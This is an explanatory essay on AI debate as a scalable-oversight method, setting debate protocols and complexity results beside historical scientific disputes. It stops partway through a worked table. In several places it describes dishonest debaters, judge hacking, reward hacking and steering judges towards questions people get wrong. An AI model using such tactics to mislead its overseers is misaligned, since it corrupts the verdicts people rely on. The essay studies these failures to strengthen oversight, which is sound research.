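# How scientific disputes were settled, and which of those means an AI debate judge can use

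## What an AI debate judge does, and how scientific disputes have ended

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. The judge is a person or a weaker AI model and usually knows less than either debater. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, in which weaker supervisors check the work of stronger AI systems. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the right answer alone will recognise it after two capable debaters have attacked each other's case.

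That promise is least secure where the true answer sounds wrong. Around 1600, a sensible listener had good grounds for rejecting the claim that the Earth turns. A stone dropped from a tower lands at the tower's foot, and it seemed that if the ground were moving east during the fall, the stone would land some way to the west. The right reply is that the stone already shares the tower's motion when it is dropped, but this depends on an idea of inertia that sounded odder than the objection. A judge who had only the two speeches would probably have decided that the Earth stands still. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for research on the human side of AI oversight, anticipates the same difficulty with advanced AI systems, whose answers may sound plausible but be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a system that learns from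 human judgments may learn no standard of truth apart from what people call the best answer.

Astronomers and physicists needed more than better speeches to settle the question of the Earth's motion. Many other disputes over surprising truths were also settled in large part by experiments, instruments, calculations and the passing of time. A debate judge can use some of these means, can find substitutes for others, and has to do without the rest.

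### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. Each debater's reward depends only on winning. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss.

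"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through has conceded that Bali beats Alaska, and should lose. The debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments instead of covering every consideration for and against each place. The judge treats that line as evidence about the whole tree. This inference holds only if the opponents are strong, because a strong opponent would have used a better objection to Bali if one existed.

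The mathematics behind the proposal replaces the human judge with *H*, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question). Without debaters, *H* can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater, Alice, may supply a statement *x*, *H* can confirm any answer for which a checkable *x* exists, which gives the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with *y*, Alice wins exactly when some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every possible *y*, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further statement adds a quantifier. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

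Counting primes shows how such a limited judge can settle a dispute. Suppose Alice gives a total for the primes below 2⁴⁰, a range of about 1.1 trillion numbers. She also gives the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then splits that half again. After forty splits, a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

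The proposal rests on the claim that, in games of this kind, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater who lies about the primes has to tell a new lie at every split until the lie is small enough to check, while the opponent only has to point to the false half each time. Irving and colleagues hope that, where the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting, and they offer the complexity results only as analogies.

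They tested the claim in one small experiment. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. The liar could pick misleading pixels but could not fake one, so the experiment supports the claim for a judge who receives true fragments of the evidence. It gives much less reason to trust a judge who hears only words.

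The original proposal uses debate to train models, with the verdict as the reward. Once training is over, the user can take a debater's answer and skip the debate. People can also run a debate to check one particular answer. Training requires so many verdicts that Irving and colleagues expect a model of human judgment to supply most of them, which leaves little room for laboratory work on each question. But an expensive test might be justified when a great deal depends on a single answer.

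In the original game, each debater chooses an answer, so neither has to defend a false one. Experimenters often assign the sides instead, with an honest debater arguing for the true answer and a dishonest debater for a false one. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer without an opponent. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always trusts it will be right half the time. If a judge does better under debate than under consultancy, the opponent has helped the judge more than a well-informed advocate alone would have.

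### What the judge believes and what the judge lacks

Irving and colleagues question their own proposal by asking whether Bob can say anything to change the judge's mind if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Psychologists use the term belief bias for the tendency to rate an argument by how well it fits what one already believes, whether or not its conclusion follows from its premises. A debate that follows a single line of argument is vulnerable to this bias, because Bob's case may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

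Rewarding debaters for winning makes the problem worse. If no argument can change the judge's mind about a false belief, a debater wins by stating that belief from the start, and two well-trained debaters will both do this. The judge then sees two strong systems agree, and neither argues for the surprising truth. Assigning opposite sides ensures that one debater argues for it, but doesn't make the judge more receptive to the argument.

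*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* compares debate to an amplifier. A judge who gives up a bias when someone exposes it may reach better verdicts than any unaided person could. But a judge who welcomes whatever confirms the bias will train debaters to supply more of it. Debate would therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability. The paper presents this threshold as an intuition. Experiments on judges' prior beliefs have since begun to test how far debate can move people.

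Bias aside, a judge lacks most of what scientists had when they settled their disputes. Of the things a judge lacks, expertise is the one debate can best make up for. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over one step in a proof thousands of pages long. Both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the statement Alice denies follows from the ones she accepts, and can rule against her. It is uncertain whether people can do this reliably with words they don't understand, and Irving and colleagues admit to some unease about it.

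Argument cannot replace an experiment in the same way. The debaters can describe an experiment, but if nobody has run it and nothing already known implies the result, they cannot work out the result by arguing. Even when the debaters know the fact, the judge needs some way to see it. Irving and colleagues observe that two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Theorists of debate use the word "oracle" for an outside source that answers this kind of question, such as a human judgment or a sensor reading.

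A judge can seldom pay for a new measurement, and has minutes or days for a question on which a scientific field might spend thirty years. The judge also has no colleagues who can repeat the work. When a physicist reports a strange result, other groups try to reproduce it with their own apparatus, and sometimes they can't. A judge who hears about a strange result during a debate has to accept or reject it on the spot.

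### Six ways disputes have ended

Freudenthal (1998), in *Controversy*, describes two traditional philosophical images of science that leave little room for long disputes. In one, scientists proceed from common ground to conclusions by secure procedures, so they have nothing to disagree about. In the other, they jump to conclusions, but valid refutations are so clear-cut that they need no long exchange of arguments.

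Cardona (2023), in *Controversias científicas y tradición filosófica*, finds the attitude behind the first image in Descartes, who held that if either of two disputants had certain and evident reasons, that person could explain them in a way that would convince the other. He concluded that persistent disagreement showed that neither side really knew. Cardona places Karl Popper in the same tradition, despite Popper's enthusiasm for criticism. Popper expected a dispute to end with a crucial experiment, which theorists design so that at least one of the rival theories can fail it.

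The central claim of AI debate resembles Descartes's rule in a weaker form. The honest debater has to persuade only the judge, and the opponent may go on objecting for ever. But the claim still supposes that the reasons now available are good enough to persuade with. In disputes over surprising truths they often were not, and the parties had to wait for something else:

- A decisive experiment produced a result that one side expected and the other had ruled out.
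- A new instrument let people observe what they had previously only argued about.
- A cheap calculation or simulation showed what a theory really implied, where intuition had misled people.
- Convergent evidence accumulated, with several lines of work, each open to different errors, supporting the same answer.
- Supporters of a theory predicted something unexpected before anyone had looked, and observers then found it.
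- A new generation of scientists, with less invested in the old view, replaced the people who had resisted the new one.

Many disputes were settled by several of these means. Generational change differs from the other five because it changes who decides rather than what people know. Newcomers may judge the evidence more fairly than their teachers did, but they may also be following a fashion.

### Resolved, closed or abandoned

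A dispute can end without anyone having found out who was right. In its wide sense, "closure" means the end of a dispute, whether or not the evidence ended it. Beauchamp objects in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987) that this use of the word blurs the difference between a final resolution and an ending that stops short of the truth. The chapter appears in *Scientific controversies* (1987), a collection of case studies edited by H. Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan.

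In the same collection, the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguishes three ways a scientific controversy can end. Scientists resolve a controversy when the evidence and arguments bring them to agree. They may instead stop arguing because something else intervenes, such as a ruling by an authority or the loss of research money, and McMullin uses the word "closure" only for this case. Finally, they abandon a controversy when they lose interest or die off and the question stays open.

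Observation settled the dispute over the steady-state universe. Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold began from what they called the perfect cosmological principle, that the universe should look essentially the same from everywhere and at all times. Cosmologists argued over steady-state and evolving models through the 1950s and 1960s. Light from distant galaxies left them long ago, so a survey of those galaxies shows an earlier universe, which the principle required to look like the present one. According to *A new perspective on Einstein's philosophy of cosmology* (2015), observations effectively ruled out the steady state, chiefly studies of how galaxies were distributed at different epochs and the discovery of the cosmic microwave background, a faint radiation that fills the sky.

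The case is encouraging because the dispute began as one over principle. McMullin sorts controversies into those over facts, theories and principles, plus a mixed kind that involves politics or morals. Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, says those over principles are the hardest to resolve, because the parties disagree about method or about what exists. Bondi and Gold's principle, however, had a consequence that astronomers could check with telescopes without first settling the philosophy. Vallverdú objects to McMullin's typology because real controversies rarely involve only one of these kinds. This gives a debate judge a reason to look for the factual part of a mixed question before hearing argument on the rest.

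Disputes that ended by other means have had both good and bad outcomes. In 1948 a session of the Soviet agricultural academy, with Stalin's approval, condemned genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's doctrine that organisms inherit characteristics acquired during life. Lysenko was wrong, and Soviet biology suffered for it until the 1960s. In 1974 the members of the American Psychiatric Association voted to uphold their board's decision to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder, and few psychiatrists would now reverse that decision. *Scientific controversies* devotes several chapters to the episode. A vote by informed people may well reflect the evidence they have read, but counting the votes adds no evidence.

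Disputes that people abandon leave even less behind. The Linguistic Society of Paris barred papers on the origin of language in its statutes of 1866, and for about a century most linguists left the question alone, unanswered, because they had too little evidence to make the argument worth having.

Sociologists of science have questioned whether anyone can draw these lines cleanly. On one influential view, no experiment decides a dispute by itself, because the losing side can always reinterpret the result, and the argument stops when holding out takes too much effort and money and does too much damage to reputations. This is partly right as history. Even in the steady-state case, a determined defender could have kept adjusting the model, and the pressure to stop was partly social. But that pressure grew because of what telescopes and radio receivers had detected, and different observations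 would have put more pressure on the other side.

An AI debate always ends, because the rules limit the number of statements, so its ending is not evidence that the judge has the right answer. Scientific disputes can also end without the right side winning, as when Lysenko's opponents fell silent. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after successive statements. If each new statement is still changing the judge's mind when the debate ends, the method is not working. A steady opinion is a sensible minimum, but a judge's opinion may also hold steady because the judge is tired, was impressed by fluent prose, or has gone back to an old belief.

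A judge whose verdicts train the debaters therefore needs resolution in McMullin's sense. The debaters learn to produce more of whatever moved the judge. If a confident tone wins, training will produce confident debaters and reward judge hacking, which is winning by exploiting a judge's weaknesses rather than by being right. A scientific community can reopen a question it closed wrongly, as Soviet biologists did with genetics, but a training run trains the next debater on the mistaken verdicts, possibly without anyone noticing the mistakes.

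One way to test a verdict is to ask whether it would have changed if the other answer had been true. If the Earth had stood still, the judge of 1600 would have heard much the same speeches about the stone and the tower, and would have given the same verdict. In the prime-counting debate, the judge ends with a number, and the winner depends on whether that number is prime.

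## Deciding which test would settle the question

The prime-counting debate ends well because both debaters know from the start that the judge will check a number. Most questions come with no such check, so the person running the debate has to look for one before the first statement. It may be a laboratory experiment, a calculation or a look at a document. Four questions help to show whether a proposed test would settle anything:

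1. Can the judge see the result in a form that neither debater can fake?
2. Do both debaters agree beforehand what each possible result would mean?
3. Does the test fit the time and money available?
4. Do the debaters already know the result, or can they predict it?

### Applying the four questions

Dropping a stone from the mast of a moving ship was an obvious way to test the argument about the tower. Opponents of a moving Earth had cited the ship, expecting the stone to land behind the mast. The French philosopher Pierre Gassendi tried it on a galley off Marseille in 1640, and the stones landed at the mast's foot. The test was inexpensive, and everyone on deck could see where the stones fell. But the result only removed an objection and didn't show that the Earth turns. Two debaters would have argued about that limit afterwards unless they had agreed on it beforehand.

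A judge who only reads text cannot observe an experiment, and either debater may invent evidence. One remedy is to choose the evidence before the debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two language models argue over who committed the crime in a detective story. Both have the whole story, and the rules forbid them to bring in outside evidence or make up facts. A debater could still lie, but anyone with the story can look up a disputed clue.

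Another remedy is to give no credit for evidence the judge cannot check. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training on feedback from AI judges, the judge has no search tool or calculator. It is instructed to count a mathematical solution as wrong if the solution relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, because the debater may have made the theorem up. An honest debater who cites a real theorem without proving it also loses under this rule. A judge who could look theorems up could be more lenient.

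Agreeing beforehand on what a result would mean helps debaters avoid tests that look impressive but decide nothing. Suppose an inventor shows the judge a box that he claims produces electricity for ever. He plugs in a lamp and it lights, but a hidden battery would light it too. If the debaters had been required to write down beforehand what a lit lamp would mean, the inventor's opponent would have pointed out that both explanations predict it. A better test would be to leave the lamp on for longer than any battery of that size could last.

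If the debaters already know the test's result, the judge only needs to see it. If they can predict the result, the judge may never have to run the test, because a debater gains nothing by making a claim that the test would refute. If neither debater can predict the result, somebody has to run the test.

A test that seems to need far more resources than the judge has may still be feasible if the judge has to carry out only a small part of it. Theorists have worked out when a small part is enough.

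### A judge who can consult an oracle

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe a task as a set of instructions, *M*, that may include yes-or-no questions to an oracle, *O*. The oracle can supply human judgments, sensor readings or search results. It is a black box, meaning that anyone can ask it questions but not see how it arrives at its answers.

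Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, discard studies with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgment, so *M* queries *O* about it.

The 2018 proposal allowed the debaters unlimited computation, which no real AI system has. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than *M* itself would take, even against an opponent with no such limit. The judge needs much less. Suppose Alice argues that the answer is yes and Bob that it is no. The rules of the debate must then meet two conditions:

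- Completeness: if the answer is yes, an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: if the answer is no, an honest Bob keeps the probability that Alice convinces the judge to at most *s*, whatever she does.

Here *c* must be above one half and *s* below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between them. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, *c* can be 1 and *s* can be 0, so the honest debater always wins.

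The simplest set of rules has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of *M*, including the oracle's answer wherever *M* asks for one.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, with at most one query to the oracle.

If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her steps must be false, so an honest Bob can always name a false step unless her answer is right. If all her steps are right, he has no error to name. For a task of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, while the number of judge queries stays constant. These rules rely on cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing each other's replies, and on letting the judge read only selected parts of the record. Without cross-examination, the debaters can repeatedly halve the computation, as in the prime count.

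The result assumes that a person with enough time could check Alice's whole record step by step, and that the debaters know how the oracle would answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the debaters' queries as predictions of what a human would say, based on what the models learned in training, so only the judge's queries take human time. After training, the debate still runs but without human judges, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

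The guarantee also depends on the oracle's accuracy. Asked whether a dropped stone keeps the tower's motion, the judge of 1600 would have said no, and a perfectly run debate would have carried that error into the verdict. Gassendi's ship experiment would have produced a better answer. Both the judge and the experiment fit the formal definition of an oracle, so the definition does not help in choosing between them.

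### When small errors change the answer

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the model to an oracle whose answers vary. Alice then states a probability at each step. In the caffeine review, she might discard a study and claim a 3/4 chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks several raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

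"Close enough" allows a small error at each step, and over a long task small errors can add up to a different answer. The theorem therefore needs a limit on how far *M* magnifies them. *M* is *K*-Lipschitz at *O* if, for every other oracle *O*′,

|P(*M* says yes using *O*) − P(*M* says yes using *O*′)| < *K* × max |P(*O* says yes) − P(*O*′ says yes)|,

where the maximum runs over all the questions anyone could ask the oracle. If no single answer's probability shifts by more than 0.01, for instance, the probability of a final yes shifts by less than 0.01 × *K*.

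Suppose *M* accepts a claim only if 10,000 studies all pass inspection. *M* always accepts if every study is certain to pass, but only about 37% of the time if each passes with probability 0.9999. Lowering each study's probability by 0.0001 lowers the chance of acceptance by 63 percentage points, so *K* is above 6,300. Now suppose *M* takes a majority vote, and each study passes with probability 3/4. The outcome barely changes until the probabilities have shifted by nearly 0.25, so *K* is about 4.

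The number of judge queries grows with *K*², so the method saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. For 10,000 steps, *K* must be well below 100, which is true for the majority vote but not for the unanimous rule. Even if the number of queries doesn't grow with *T*, it can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million samples of the disputed answer when *K* is 1. A tighter analysis could probably reduce this a great deal, but nobody could run the current protocol with human raters.

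*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a proof of the theorem's correctness in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof counts only oracle queries toward running time and leaves out the bounds on memory. It does not show whether human raters behave like the oracle in the theorem, which is an empirical question.

The Lipschitz condition deals with small shifts in many answers. A judge with a firm false belief poses a different problem, because they get a few questions wrong nearly every time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a proposal from the UK government's AI Security Institute, assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which. Bob may overwrite the human answers to any set of questions up to that size. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can then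 win only with an argument that survives every such set of errors.

It is hard to say which set of questions ε is a fraction of. People may rarely be wrong about the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions that people nearly always get wrong. Disputes over surprising truths often involve many such questions. ε is also hard to measure where nobody has trusted answers to compare with the human ones.

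### Why the second debater matters

The complexity theory theorem IP = PSPACE seems to make the second debater unnecessary. It shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the true answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that debate can handle, and has almost no chance of convincing it of a false one.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The verifier can then test the resulting formula at randomly chosen numbers, such as 7, where a lie is very likely to show up. The verifier can't do this if the formula contains a human judgment, because a rater can decide whether a study has a flaw but can't answer when part of the study's description is a 7 instead of a 0 or 1.

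A result relativises if it still holds when all parties can consult the same black box, called an oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, but the corresponding theorem for debate does, because the debaters only take turns choosing statements and the judge evaluates the outcome at the end. The judge can consult the oracle then without changing the earlier steps. A human judge is a black box for these purposes, so a theorem that does not relativise has little bearing on debates that people judge.

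In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for cases in which one prover is enough. They object that debate needs two equally able AI systems with the right incentives, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can relativise for all computations. With only one prover, no opponent can point out a false oracle answer, so if the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

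Their main positive result covers robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In the most efficient version, the AI system proceeds as follows:

1. It commits to a complete list of questions and answers by sending a cryptographic fingerprint, which prevents it from changing the list later.
2. It proves that the final output follows from the list.
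3. It reveals entries that the judge picks at random, and the judge checks those against the oracle.

The number of entries the judge must check is proportional to 1/ε. With ε at 1%, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of exposing an AI system that had falsified more than 1% of the list. The guarantee holds only against a cheat with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also show that one query is enough if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. A database can be encoded as such a polynomial, but human judgment is not known to have that structure.

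The single-prover method therefore suits claims that would still hold despite a few errors. When a single error would overturn the claim, random checks are nearly useless, and the judge needs an opponent who knows where to look for the error.

### How many queries debate needs

The constant in doubly-efficient debate counts questions to the oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count everything the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity, DQC(*f*), as the smallest number of bits of the input and the debaters' statements that a judge must inspect to decide a yes-or-no problem *f* correctly. Their main theorem is

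PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)},

where *n* is the length of the input in bits. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a limited amount of fixed advice for each input length. The theorem means that any problem a debate can decide efficiently needs a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

The upper bound comes from rules like those for the 10,000-step task. If a circuit with *s* logic gates computes *f*, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads log₂ *s* bits to get the gate's number and three more to check its output against its two inputs. So DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂ *s* + 3.

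If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge needs at least log₂ *n* queries, because with fewer it could never reach some of those bits. Choosing queries at random lowers this minimum by at most three queries if the judge may be wrong up to a third of the time.

For an input of a million bits, the paper gives a lower bound of about 20 queries. A harder problem may need more, but 43 queries are enough for a circuit with a trillion gates. Both numbers are tiny compared with the size of the computation. Proving that debate needs many more queries would be difficult, because a proof that some problem in NP requires log₂ *n* + 6 queries would also show that it requires circuits of at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound known for such problems, according to the paper, is about 5*n*.

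These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues leaves open what happens to the count when the debaters have realistic computing limits, and when some of the queries go to human judgment.

### Ten thousand one-hour checks

Suppose a claim about a drug's safety rests on 10,000 patient files, and an expert needs an hour to decide whether each file supports the claim. Checking them all would take one person about five years, but the judge can pay for only a few hours of work.

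If the claim holds only when every file supports it, Alice submits a table with her answer for each file and may not change it afterwards. Bob, who knows the files as well as she does, names number 7,312 as one that doesn't support the claim. An expert reads that file, and if Bob is right, Alice loses. The judge could have five experts read it to guard against one expert's mistake, and this would take only five hours in total. Without Bob, checking five random files would find a single false entry once in 2,000 attempts.

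This arrangement passes on all four questions. The files existed before the debate, so neither debater can invent one. Both accept that a single file that doesn't support the claim refutes it. The test takes at most five hours, and the debaters can predict what an expert would say. The time saved depends mostly on their ability to predict this, because Bob must know which entry is false.

Suppose Bob knows only that something is wrong somewhere in Alice's table. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of checks he needs then depends on how easily errors could overturn her claim, measured by the table's fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Each entry is given a weight, so that any set of errors that would change the result has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest total weight the whole table can have. If Alice's claim is false and Bob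 picks an entry at random in proportion to these weights, he picks a false entry with probability at least 1/ρ.

If all 10,000 files must support the claim, one error changes the result, so every entry needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 10,000. If a majority is enough and Alice lists two-thirds of the files (about 6,667) as supportive, her claim is false only if at least a quarter of those entries (about 1,667) are wrong, so ρ is 4.

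| Situation | Hours of checking |
|---|---|
| The judge checks every file | 10,000 |
| Every file must support the claim, and Bob knows a false entry | 1 to 5 |
| Every file must support the claim, and Bob doesn't know which single entry is false | 9,500 for a 95% chance of finding it |
| A majority is enough, Alice claims two-thirds, and Bob doesn't know which entries are false | 11 for a 95% chance of finding one |

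In Li and colleagues' debate, Bob may object that Alice's argument is too sensitive, and she loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Alice therefore needs an argument with some redundancy. This rule is sensible for claims that rest on fallible judgments, but it excludes some true claims. A mathematical proof with one false step proves nothing, so an honest debater whose only argument is a long proof would lose.

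If the answer for each file depends on further claims, and those on others, through *d* levels in all, the number of checks grows as ρ^*d*. Li and colleagues prove that no debate that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better, unless the debaters can tell which steps are false. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one query here, but its debaters have to work through every branch of the argument, which is usually impossible.

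### Results that neither debater knows

The judge needs so few checks in doubly-efficient debate because the protocol assumes the debaters can consult the oracle as often as they like. That assumption is reasonable in the caffeine review because a model that has read a great deal of human writing can often predict what an expert would say about a study, and an expert is available to settle occasional disagreements.

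If the 10,000 files are replaced with 10,000 experiments that nobody has run, the formal model looks the same, because a sensor reading counts as an oracle answer. But Alice can only fill in her table by guessing, and Bob doesn't know which guesses are wrong. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes that the debaters can obtain these answers.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the 2023 paper, partly addresses this problem. It adds a second oracle to represent what the AI systems know, which may answer "I don't know". These gaps in knowledge are enough to break a debate that relies on the second oracle. Alice can fill the gaps with answers, exactly one of which is false, and if neither debater knows which, Bob has to check every step. Theorists call this an obfuscated argument.

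In that model, however, enough computation would still expose the false answer, whereas computation can seldom make up for a missing experiment. A judge who decides a question from the speeches when the experiment is missing rewards whichever guess sounded better. It would be safer to leave the question undecided or have the experiment done.

The debaters can still help to choose the experiment and agree on what its result would mean. In the 1730s, French astronomers disagreed about the shape of the Earth. Newton's theory implied that it was flattened at the poles, while Jacques Cassini's measurements in France suggested that it was elongated. Both sides agreed that a longer degree of latitude in the far north would mean the Earth was flattened. The Academy of Sciences sent expeditions to Peru in 1735 and Lapland in 1736, and the Lapland party returned in 1737 having measured a longer degree.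 A debate in Paris could have produced the agreement about what a longer degree would mean, but settling the question still required the measurement in Lapland.

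## Settling a dispute by calculation or simulation

Some disputes can be settled without new observations, because the answer follows from things both sides already accept. People can still argue about such a question for years if intuition favours the wrong answer. They did so over the Monty Hall puzzle, which asks whether a contestant should switch doors, until simulations convinced many of the doubters. Calculation is the easiest method for a debate judge to use, because it often takes only minutes, either debater can supply the program, and anyone can run it again.

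### Three coin flips and the hot hand

Basketball players and fans have long believed in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this on 26 players from Cornell University's teams. Each player took up to 100 shots from a distance at which they would make about half. After three or more hits in a row, the players made 49% of their next shots on average, and after three or more misses they made 45%. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the psychologists concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. For the next thirty years most researchers agreed, although professional players and coaches did not.

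The psychologists had taken for granted that a player with no hot hand would do equally well after hits and after misses. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that this is false. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times and writes down every flip that comes straight after heads. What share of the flips on the paper will be heads, on average? Nearly everyone Miller and Sanjurjo asked said half. The eight equally likely sequences give a different answer:

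| Sequence | Flips that follow heads | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Six of the sequences have at least one flip to write down. The average share for those six is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12, or about 42%.

The coin is still fair, and four of the eight flips in the middle column are heads. The average is below half because it gives each sequence equal weight, however many flips the sequence contributes. HHH contributes two heads but counts the same as HTT, which contributes one tails.

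For *n* flips of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, the expected share is

*p*/(1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)) − (1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1),

a formula for which *Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic* (2024) gives a short derivation. Three flips of a fair coin give 2/3 − 1/4 = 5/12. With 100 flips the share is about 49.5%, so the bias almost disappears. It is much larger for longer streaks. In 100 flips, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is only 35%.

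The 1985 study subtracted each player's share of hits after three straight misses from the share after three straight hits. The first share is biased upward and the second downward, so a player with no hot hand who takes 100 shots and makes half of them should seem 8 percentage points worse after hits than after misses. The 25 Cornell players for whom the gap could be calculated seemed 3 points better after hits, on average. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias, the average gap rose to 13 points, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA was 12 points better than the median one in the 2015–16 season.

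They also shuffled each player's hits and misses and compared the gap in the real sequence with the gaps in the shuffled ones. This comparison needs no correction because the bias affects all the sequences alike. It also showed a hot hand.

A judge who distrusts the algebra could use a bet that Miller and Sanjurjo describe. A debater who insists that the average share of heads among flips that follow heads is one half ought to be willing to take it. A ticket costs $5, and the seller flips a fair coin four times. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the flips that follow heads are heads, and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or no flip follows heads, the seller starts again. The ticket is worth only $4, although the bet looks fair, because four of the sixteen possible sequences pay, six lose and six lead to another round.

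### What the enumeration left open

The list of eight sequences settled the argument about the arithmetic, but not whether basketball players have hot hands. Answering that depends on how many shots researchers have recorded.

Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, accept the bias and use the same kind of rearrangement test. They set a strict standard that limits the chance of even one false alarm among the 26 players. Only one player met it, labelled Shooter 109, who made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 out of 18. Miller and Sanjurjo had instead counted the players who passed an ordinary significance test and found five out of 25, more than chance would usually produce. Ritzwoller and Romano calculate that all four controlled shooting experiments they examined were too small to detect streaks of a realistic size.

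Simonsohn (2020), in *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*, praises Miller and Sanjurjo's discovery but argues that people still believe in a stronger hot hand than exists. In another part of the 1985 study, players bet on whether they would make their next shot. The correlation between making a shot and betting on making the next was 0.40, while the correlation between making a shot and making the next was 0.05. The bias cannot explain this difference, because both figures concern the same shots. Miller and Sanjurjo reply that the bets are weak evidence of the probabilities the players had in mind. A player whose confidence rises from 49.9% to 50.1% might switch from betting on a miss to betting on a hit.

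A judge deciding whether the hot hand is an illusion could therefore settle the arithmetic in minutes and still be unable to give a verdict. Splitting the question before the debate would help keep a debater who is right about the coin flips from getting credit for being right about basketball.

### Checking one step of a long calculation

A judge can list eight sequences by hand but may be unable to rerun a simulation with millions of steps. The halving method that Irving and colleagues use to count primes also works for any process that follows a fixed rule from one step to the next. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the starting state and the rule but disagree about the state after 1,024 steps. The debate then runs as follows:

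1. Alice states the result after 1,024 steps and after 512 steps.
2. Bob names the half that contains an error. If he accepts her result for step 512, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first.
3. Alice states the result at the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again.
4. When a single step remains, the judge applies the rule once and compares the result with Alice's.

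Suppose Alice's results are right up to step 699 and wrong from step 700 onwards. Ten midpoints are enough to isolate the false step:

| Step for which Alice states the result | Bob's reply | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | Right | 513 to 1,024 |
| 768 | Wrong | 513 to 768 |
| 640 | Right | 641 to 768 |
| 704 | Wrong | 641 to 704 |
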